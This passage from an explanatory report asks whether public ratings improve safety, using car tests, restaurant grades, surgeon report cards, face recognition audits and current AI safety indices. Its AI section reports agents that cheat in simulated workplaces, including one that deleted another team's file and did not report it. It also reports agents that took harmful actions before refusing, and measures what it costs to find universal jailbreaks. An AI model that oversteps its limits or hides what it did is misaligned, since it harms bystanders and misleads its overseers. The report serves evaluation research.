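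Carmakers may also have improved their cars early because they expected the law to require it, regardless of what buyers thought. The US government later adopted requirements for head restraints and roof strength that resembled those for a good IIHS grade, and it raised the speed of its compulsory frontal test to match NHTSA's rating test.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a window card showing the grade from their latest hygiene inspection: A for 90 points or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89 and C for 70 to 79. Cities in the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the card, and they introduced the requirement at different times. This let Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compare restaurants with and without the cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003).

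After Los Angeles introduced grade cards for restaurants, inspection scores rose. Customers also began to respond to hygiene, with revenue rising by about 6% at restaurants with an A and falling by about 1% at those with a C. Higher scores alone would be weak evidence of better hygiene, since inspectors might add a point to lift a restaurant from 89 to an A. Jin and Leslie therefore compared hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. They estimated that the cards had cut admissions by 20%, and that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall. For years this was a standard example of a rating that made a product safer.

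Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards. Illness there was bound to fall once the outbreak ended, even without the cards. If an outbreak raised admissions from 100 a month to 125, for example, the return to normal would look like a 20% improvement.

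Ho and colleagues then applied the same method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect. The 20% figure therefore no longer supports the claim that grades reduce illness, though Ho and colleagues did not prove that grades have no effect, which would be hard to do. The re-analysis of illness does not affect the separate evidence that customers paid attention to the cards.

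### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. Surgeons who take sicker patients lose more of them, so both states used a formula to adjust the rates for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the formula leaves out. Suppose the formula gives a patient a 4% risk of death and the surgeon thinks it is really 10%. Operating on such patients will make the surgeon's record look worse, even if surgery is their best chance.

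In *Is More Information Better?*, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) examined whether report cards led surgeons or hospitals to choose easier cases. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with states that did not, before and after publication. In New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients' hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough measure of how ill they had been, fell by about 4–5% relative to other states. Surgeons or hospitals seemed to be choosing healthier patients.

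To find out whether patients suffered, the researchers followed everyone who had a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, because a hospital can improve its own death rate without helping anyone by turning away its sickest patients. The report cards led to patients being treated in hospitals better suited to their needs, but overall, treatment cost more and results were worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

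Studies disagree about whether published ratings led surgeons to turn away severely ill patients. In *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*, Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among older patients within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide. They found no sign that more New Yorkers had to leave the state for an operation. But their study included only people who had surgery, not those whom surgeons turned away, so the research on all heart attack patients is more convincing on this point. That research also fits the results of *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 1996), a survey of Pennsylvania's heart specialists in which 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing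 to operate on severely ill patients.

An AI developer could improve a score in a similar way, by withdrawing a model from difficult work such as medical advice. The model would make fewer dangerous mistakes, but people who needed the advice might get worse help elsewhere.

### Companies with poor environmental ratings

Ratings of cars, restaurants and surgeons assess a product or service. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel (2010), studied something closer to a company scorecard. KLD, a private rating agency, rated companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid polluters. In the early 2000s it began rating many more companies, which had not asked to be rated. The paper compared several hundred firms' emissions of toxic chemicals before and after this expansion.

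Firms that got a poor rating later cut their emissions more than firms with a better rating or none. They responded more strongly where improvement was cheap and in heavily regulated industries, where a bad reputation with officials could be expensive. This is encouraging for scorecards because the rated firms were not selling safety to their customers. The pressure came from investors and perhaps regulators.

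The result has weaknesses. A firm may get a poor rating after an unusually dirty year and then return to normal without changing anything, although the comparison with unrated firms helps to rule this out. Companies also report their own emissions to the US government, so some of the fall could reflect changes in how they estimated them. The ratings were also uneven in quality. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), an earlier study by Chatterji, Toffel and David Levine, found that KLD's marks against a company helped to predict its later pollution, but its marks in a company's favour did not.

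### What raters of AI have to do without

Researchers could compare each of these ratings with events outside the rater's control, such as road deaths, hospital admissions or toxic emissions. Such a comparison overturned the restaurant result. AI has no similar public record. American crash data identify the vehicle and count the drivers who survived, so researchers can calculate a death rate. But someone who loses money to a fraudulent message rarely learns whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which one, and outsiders don't know how many harmless messages the same model wrote. A rater can show that one model refuses more requests to help with fraud than another, but not that fewer people are defrauded as a result.

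Car researchers also have years to collect evidence. Teoh and Monfort needed nine calendar years of crash data to find a 12% difference, and they published it 11 years after the test began. Cars stay on the road long enough for such a finding to be useful. Leading AI developers may replace a model within months, before anyone could collect enough evidence of the harm it did.

IIHS also kept using its original frontal test from 1995 to 2024, so a good grade meant much the same thing from year to year. Carmakers knew exactly what the test involved, but this did limited harm because a car that holds together at 40 mph in a laboratory should also do so in a similar crash on the road. By contrast, AI raters have to keep their questions secret or replace them, and replacing them makes scores from different years hard to compare.

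Drivers, diners and patients also had their own safety at stake, which buyers of AI often don't. Euro NCAP's car ratings suggest a partial solution, because they count the protection of pedestrians and cyclists towards the same stars as the protection of occupants. A buyer who cares only about the people inside the car therefore still rewards a maker for protecting those outside. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* cites research that linked higher Euro NCAP pedestrian scores to less severe injuries, which is some evidence that the scores reflect real differences in protection. A rater of AI could likewise combine harm to customers and harm to strangers in one grade.

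## What did government tests and named audits change in face recognition?

The US government has publicly tested face recognition since about 2000. Accuracy has improved greatly, but mainly because developers switched to neural networks. A 2018 audit is better evidence that publicity can change an AI product. It named three companies, and all three released improved software within seven months of learning the results.

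### How the government's test works

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the tests. A developer sends NIST an encrypted, ready-to-run program, according to NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. NIST doesn't ask for the source code or training data. It runs the program on its own computers, using photographs that developers can't see. It publishes all the results with the developer's name and refuses anonymous entries. Companies can quote their results in advertising if they add that NIST does not endorse the product.

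Developers also learn from the tests. Kaye's *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence* quotes Patrick Grother, who led the testing, as saying that vendors "generally have no idea" how their accuracy compares with their rivals'.

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the system treats the photos as showing the same person. The system makes a false match when photos of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match when two photos of the same person fall short of it.

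Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of photos in which both show the same person, and 1 million pairs in which they show different people. If 20 of the same-person pairs score below the threshold, the false non-match rate is 2%. If 10 of the different-person pairs reach the threshold, the false match rate is 1 in 100,000. A stricter threshold might cut false matches from 10 to 2 but raise false non-matches from 20 to 40.

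A false non-match often means only that someone has to try again to unlock a phone. A false match can be much worse, especially when the software searches a large database. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, the casino can expect about 5 false alarms a day (10,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000). If the rate were 100 times higher, it could expect almost 500 false alarms a day.

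When police run such a search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Grother describes how American police wrongly arrested two men, Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, after face recognition searches. Neither man was a customer of the company that made the software, so the harm fell on third parties.

### How much of the progress came from testing?

In NIST's tests, 5% of searches failed in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, according to Kaye. By 2018, algorithms from at least 28 developers outperformed the best one from late 2013. In early 2023, the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had cut its errors in a test with visa and border photos by more than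 40% since its 2025 submission. Grother lists four remaining causes of errors: very poor photos, long-term ageing, children and injuries.

Face recognition failures fell by a fifth from 2010 to 2014 and by 95% from 2014 to 2018. NIST was already testing the technology in 2010, so its tests alone can't explain the faster improvement after 2014. The main change was the arrival of deep neural networks, which could recognize faces even in poor photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes how scores also rose on academic benchmarks that NIST did not run, until many were close to the maximum. Most of the gain would therefore probably have happened without NIST.

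The tests may still have helped the new methods spread by showing developers how far behind they were and giving buyers a reason to switch. The size of any such effect is hard to estimate because no comparable group of developers worked without access to NIST's results.

Customers want accuracy even without public tests. A police force buys face recognition to find people, so developers already had good reason to reduce failed searches. Errors that mainly hurt people other than the buyer are a better test of whether publicity can make a company spend more on safety.

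### An audit that named three companies

In 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies a face as male or female. Some mainstream collections of test photos had as few as 5% darker-skinned faces, so a product could do badly on those faces and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru instead used photos of members of parliament, about 46% of whom had darker skin. They tested online services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) as ordinary customers, without the companies' consent.

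In December 2017 the researchers sent their study, *Gender Shades*, to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ with the company names removed, to give them time to respond. *The New York Times* reported the results with the names on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the study at a conference later that month. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

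Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the difference between each company's highest and lowest error rates across four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
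|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The rate was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos, which had not been named. The named companies also made fewer errors overall, so they had not improved results for one group by making them worse for others.

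### Did being named cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini's study is among the most direct evidence that publishing a score can change an AI product. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, so the audit very likely influenced them. But the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it appears.

Nobody had run this test on those two companies in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Amazon's software was presumably never worse than random guessing, which would give an error rate of 50%, so its error rate for darker-skinned women is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 19 points. But a fall of that size would still have been larger than IBM's.

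Five companies is also a very small sample. Even if naming had no effect, the three named companies would have the three smallest gaps one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three companies out of five. This calculation assumes that the researchers picked companies at random, but they chose the original three partly for their market share, Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem too, although it had less reason to fear embarrassment.

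IBM's speed is another reason for doubt. A large company may struggle to collect new data, retrain a model and release it in 66 days, so IBM may have started some of the work before the warning arrived.

The improvement may also be partly specific to the benchmark. The researchers hadn't given the companies the photographs, but the published study contained enough information to rebuild the set. IBM tested its new version on its own replica and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up audit measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted the more likely answer every time. IBM's figure might suit a customer who discards uncertain answers, but it isn't comparable with the auditors'. Nobody repeated the audit on new faces at the time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement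 applied to other photographs.

Naming probably did speed up the improvement, though the results for these five companies don't show by how much. It is also unclear whether the pressure came from customers, as the follow-up includes no evidence of lost sales. It describes pressure from the press, civil rights groups, politicians and some of Amazon's shareholders, who asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police. The follow-up also suggests that naming several competitors together made each afraid of being left behind.

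In June 2020, during widespread protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. The audit had helped draw attention to the issue, but because of the protests, these decisions cannot be credited to a benchmark.

### What NIST found when it compared groups

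*Gender Shades* tested whether software could tell men from women, not whether it could recognize a particular person. The two tasks use different methods, so improving one does not necessarily improve the other. Buolamwini criticized NIST's tests for focusing on overall performance, which can hide how a technology affects different groups.

In December 2019 NIST published a study of those differences, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka wanted to find out whether face recognition had problems like those found in gender classification. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of 8 million people. The photos came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

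False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With the good-quality immigration photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. False non-match rates varied much less, often by a factor of less than 3.

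A test of overall accuracy could easily miss this, because a system normally uses one threshold for everyone. A system with an average false match rate of 1 in 100,000 can have a much lower rate for one group and a much higher rate for another.

The study also gave some evidence that developers could fix the problem. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, perhaps because their developers had trained them on more of those faces. A few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. ITIF, a think tank that defended the technology, emphasized this result in *The Critics Were Wrong*.

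Others argued that the ratios made small risks look large. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. The rate for Black women is ten times the rate for white men, but the trade association points out that it is still only one in a thousand. That is reassuring for someone unlocking a phone, but in a search the software makes many comparisons. At 0.1%, checking one innocent visitor against the casino's list of 500 cheats would produce a false alarm about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A sensible operator would use a stricter threshold, but would then miss more real cheats.

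### Have the gaps closed?

NIST now publishes how each named algorithm's false alarm rates differ between demographic groups, and some differences are still very large. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, includes an algorithm whose searches gave about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women.

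Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database NIST searched. It contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and so offered more chances of a false match. If most false matches are between people of the same sex and region, the software itself would account for a roughly 60-fold gap.

In June 2026 Grother presented one-to-one results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. Its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The second rate is over 200 times the first, but the two groups differ in age, sex and country, so the gap is larger than a comparison between regions alone would show.

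Researchers outside NIST have found smaller gaps. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested several systems on photographs of real people. In one system, the false match rate for the worst-affected ethnic group was 8.7 times that for the least affected. In seven open systems, the ratio ranged from 2.8 to 3.6. The study used different photos and broader groups than NIST, so the lower ratios don't prove that gaps have shrunk since 2019.

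Some companies have started to compete on this measure. In 2022 Idemia advertised that its false match rates were nearly identical across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Paravision tells customers in *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* that in June 2023 it had by far the lowest worst-case false match rate in NIST's test. Companies wouldn't advertise these results if they thought no customer cared. But some algorithms already had no detectable gap in 2019, so good results from a few leaders today are weak evidence that publishing test results improved the industry as a whole.

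A gap in error rates between groups is also hard to turn into a fair score. An algorithm with almost no errors for one group and slightly more for another can have a worse ratio than one that makes many errors for both. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes NIST's attempts to solve this problem. A developer could improve its ratio without helping anyone by making more errors for the group it served best. NIST therefore lists the error rates beside the ratios.

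### The companies that stayed away

NIST can test only the software that developers send it. Kaye reported that Microsoft took part in the 2018 test and was among the best performers, but that Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not enter. Apple had less reason to enter, since its Face ID system unlocks the company's own devices, but Amazon was promoting its Rekognition service to police.

Amazon's stated reason was that Rekognition ran in its cloud and nobody could download it for testing elsewhere. This was an obstacle because NIST accepts only software it can run on its own machines. If NIST had sent its photographs to Amazon's servers, it would have lost control of images it keeps secret to make the test fair. Critics answered that Microsoft also sold face recognition through the cloud and had still prepared a version for NIST. Amazon could presumably have done the same, although it might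 have argued that such a version would not represent the whole service.

Amazon stayed away from the government tests, but Raji and Buolamwini could still include it in their follow-up audit because they could use Rekognition like any other customer. They measured how well it classified gender, so the audit didn't show how often it would match the wrong person, which a police force needs to know when choosing a system.

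Competitors tried to make it harder for developers to avoid testing. In December 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a law that would require companies to let third parties test their face recognition for accuracy and unfair bias. Microsoft had done well in NIST's test, so it stood to gain from such a law. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reports that in 2020 Rank One, another developer, said buyers should avoid vendors who had not submitted an algorithm for three years or more. The passage that the article summarizes did not name any of these vendors.

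Economic theory predicts that buyers will treat a company's silence as a bad sign, but they first have to notice it. NIST doesn't record when a company withdraws before NIST receives its software, so buyers can't distinguish a company that never considered the test from one that withdrew because of its own internal results.

### Did buyers use the results, and did they get the software that NIST tested?

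NIST results matter in at least part of the market. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls an evaluation "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and says that some explicitly require one. Consistent with this, developers keep submitting new versions. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, also from Biometric Update, reports that the latest one-to-one results in March 2026 included two newcomers and half a dozen returning companies. But a trade publication's general statement doesn't show how many contracts require an evaluation or how often a better result decided who won one.

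Government agencies and large companies buy much of the face recognition software sold, and they can afford staff who understand a false match rate. Ratings may therefore work better in this market than in one where most buyers are individuals. NIST also publishes separate results for different uses. An airline that wants to board passengers automatically needs a system that rarely makes false matches, while detectives who check every candidate themselves may prefer one that rarely misses the right person.

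However, the algorithm that NIST tests may not be the one the buyer gets. NIST's rules require a submission to be stable, but it needn't be on sale or in use. Grother and colleagues described the 189 algorithms in their 2019 study as prototypes. The Security Industry Association argues that many are at an early stage and that companies are less likely to sell the weaker ones. If so, NIST's worst results exaggerate the problem in real products. NIST's results could also understate it, since a developer could submit its best prototype and sell something cheaper. Car raters who buy their test cars from dealers have less of this problem.

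NIST limits one form of this trick by publishing how fast each algorithm runs and how much memory it needs, so buyers could see if a company had entered a very accurate but impractically slow program. But buyers can't learn from the published figures which version a supplier has installed. Grother warns about old algorithms that remain in use after better ones are available, and advises buyers to require regular updates in their contracts.

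Even the version of an algorithm that NIST tested can perform badly on poor photographs. NIST looks for differences between groups using high-quality portraits, whereas a shop may rely on a small, blurred face from a ceiling camera. Low resolution can cause false matches. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after finding that its system had produced thousands of false matches. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test the algorithm they use on their own images, which would also show whether a supplier had sold them a worse algorithm than the one it sent to NIST.

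## Who rates AI models and developers now, and how are the scores made?

Most public ratings of AI safety come from non-profits, universities and testing companies, although government institutes test models too. Anthropic and OpenAI usually finish near the top and xAI near the bottom, but the order can change completely from one kind of risk to another. Many raters have ties to companies they rate.

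### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute started its AI Safety Index because it thought competition rewarded profit over safety and hoped comparable grades would put companies' reputations at stake. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts can test a model before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. The evidence came from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey.

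Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall results and the results for two of the domains. "Current harms" covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use, and "existential safety" covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

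| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | No |
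| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The letter grades hide some detail because the institute rounds down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and got the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower. The overall grade can also mislead someone who only wants a well-behaved model. Meta came fourth overall but did worse on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no published safety framework.

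Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, regardless of how many indicators it has. Existential safety has four and information sharing has ten, so a typical existential-safety indicator counts about two and a half times as much as an information-sharing one. A rater who cared mainly about today's harms would probably choose different weights, which might change Anthropic's lead.

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Answering is itself one of the indicators, and it lets a company describe good practices that it hasn't published. Careful companies may also be more willing to answer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell whether a company does little or just doesn't disclose much. It can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't grade some important practices, such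 as spending on security against model theft, because companies rarely reveal them.

The institute also acknowledges that safety culture is hard to document, that the experts' backgrounds affect their judgments, and that benchmarks miss harms such as suicides after long conversations with a chatbot. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute organized that statement, so it grades companies partly on whether they agree with its own campaign. The effect on the total is small, since this is one of ten indicators in one domain.

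### Grading what companies promise

A narrower scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers only companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages that supported it and a suggestion for improvement. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore point to the exact passage, which it can't do when the score is an average of confidential grades.

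Among the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting promises that a competitor has already made.

The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best practices would score 75% there, but the median score was 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the promises were also vague. For example, a company can't break a promise that it "may consider" pausing development.

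These scores rate companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not do what they have written. They also warn that the criteria measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. A careful company that wrote little down would score badly. The comparison with nuclear power may also be harsh on a young industry, though it seems fair for companies that themselves warn of catastrophic risks.

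Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the data, computing power and labour behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI finished in the middle. A company can earn points for describing a risky practice openly, so a high score doesn't mean its models are safe. But disclosure gives outsiders more to check, and raters such as the Future of Life Institute depend on that kind of information.

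### Testing whether models refuse

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, released on 1 December 2026, tests how models respond to harmful requests. It combines five evaluations. Four adapt public ones (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. The index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, hacking or child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political opinions, where people disagree about the right answer, but Artificial Analysis plans to cover more of them later.

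A model that refused everything would score well if the index included only harmful requests, so it also includes harmless requests on the same subjects. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent but should explain how hospitals treat someone exposed to one. The final score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

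The weights in a score can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 75% and answers 95%. In a weighted average where refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, A scores 80 ((2 × 90 + 60) ÷ 3) and B scores about 82. If it counts three times as much, A scores 82.5 and B scores 80. A chemistry teacher would probably prefer B under either formula, because A refuses 40% of harmless requests.

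Scale Labs, which publishes FORTRESS, ranks models on its leaderboard by their tendency to give harmful answers and shows the rate of unnecessary refusals beside that score. Buyers can decide how much each measure matters, but a reader who looks only at the ranks would still favour an overcautious model.

Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without safety filters, which can put them at a disadvantage to closed models. Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model each refuse 85% of harmful requests without a filter, and the closed model's filter stops two-thirds of the rest. The closed model would score 95% on refusals and the open-weight model 85%, even though the models themselves refuse equally often. The comparison is fair if the concern is misuse by criminals, who can download the open-weight model and run it without a filter, but it is less fair for a bank that would add its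 own filter.

AILuminate (2024), from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a similar test to give AI systems one of five grades, from poor to excellent. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and bad legal or medical advice. Trained AI evaluators judge each response, and the grade depends mostly on how the system compares with a reference system. If the reference system gave unacceptable answers to 4% of requests, a system that did so for 1.5% would be "very good", one at 5% "good", one at 8% "fair" and one above 12% "poor". An "excellent" system must stay below 0.1% regardless of the reference system's rate, and no system met that standard when the benchmark launched in December 2024.

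Grades like these are easier to read than percentages, but they are relative, so an unchanged model could lose a grade if MLCommons replaced the reference with a safer system. MLCommons kept half of the original 24,000 prompts secret.

### Testing how much an attack costs

AI models can refuse an ordinary request more easily than they can resist someone who keeps trying. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the non-profit FAR.AI (2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a method of evading safeguards that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. Researchers broke known jailbreaks into their components, wrote software to recombine them and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

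The cost depends on how many attacks the software must try before one works. For example, if each attempt cost $2 and one in 30 succeeded, finding a working attack would cost about $60 on average. When every attempt fails, researchers can only estimate a minimum cost.

xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break. An attack that worked in every area cost $58 to find, and one that worked only for hacking cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

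These figures assume an attacker with little skill. In some models, attackers with expertise in building on successful attacks could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also tested only a selection of known attacks, so the two stronger models could still be vulnerable to others. The dollar amounts measure how hard an attack is to find and don't account for how much damage it would do.

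FAR.AI's results also show a limit to what customers can achieve by choosing safer models, because an attacker can use whichever capable model is easiest to break. Even if a rating persuaded 90% of customers to leave that model, the attacker could still use it unless its developer fixed or withdrew it. A public ranking might even help attackers choose a model. Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI therefore published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI.

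### Testing how agents behave

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on the same day as the Artificial Analysis index, has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The cheating test from the invoice example uses 11 simulated workplaces and repeats each scenario variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

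Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Small differences in this list may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of the best Gemini 4 model but is very unlikely to be close to Grok's.

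The tracker also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models. In its November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the lowest rate among the 24 models, and 11.4% succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the highest. Human attackers can invent attacks that a fixed set of questions wouldn't cover, but they put more effort into some models than others.

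Another company, Arena, which is known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, published an agent safety leaderboard on 3 December. (It is unrelated to Gray Swan's competitions, which are also called "Arena".) According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, mostly about hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave 15 open-weight models each request five times in a simulated environment without internet access, and other AI models judged whether the tested models had helped.

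On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, helped least often (3.6%), followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot (8.4%). MiniMax's M3.1 Flash helped most often (44.2%). Given five tries at each request, it helped at least once with 68.3% of them. If every request had the same chance of success, that figure would be about 95% (1 − 0.558⁵). The model therefore refused some requests fairly consistently and helped with others, so an attacker might gain more by rewording a request than by repeating it.

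凤凰网 also reports that agents often acted before they refused. When a model's first step was to use a tool, it helped 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking some action. A benchmark that checked only the final message would count these cases as successes, even if the agent had sent a fraudulent email.

### Do the rankings agree?

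Four large developers appear in the Future of Life Institute's index, FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's cheating test. The table shows each developer's best result in the cheating test.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute score | Cost to jailbreak, FAR.AI | Cheating rate, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
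| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | 0.65 | $58 (Grok 4.5) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

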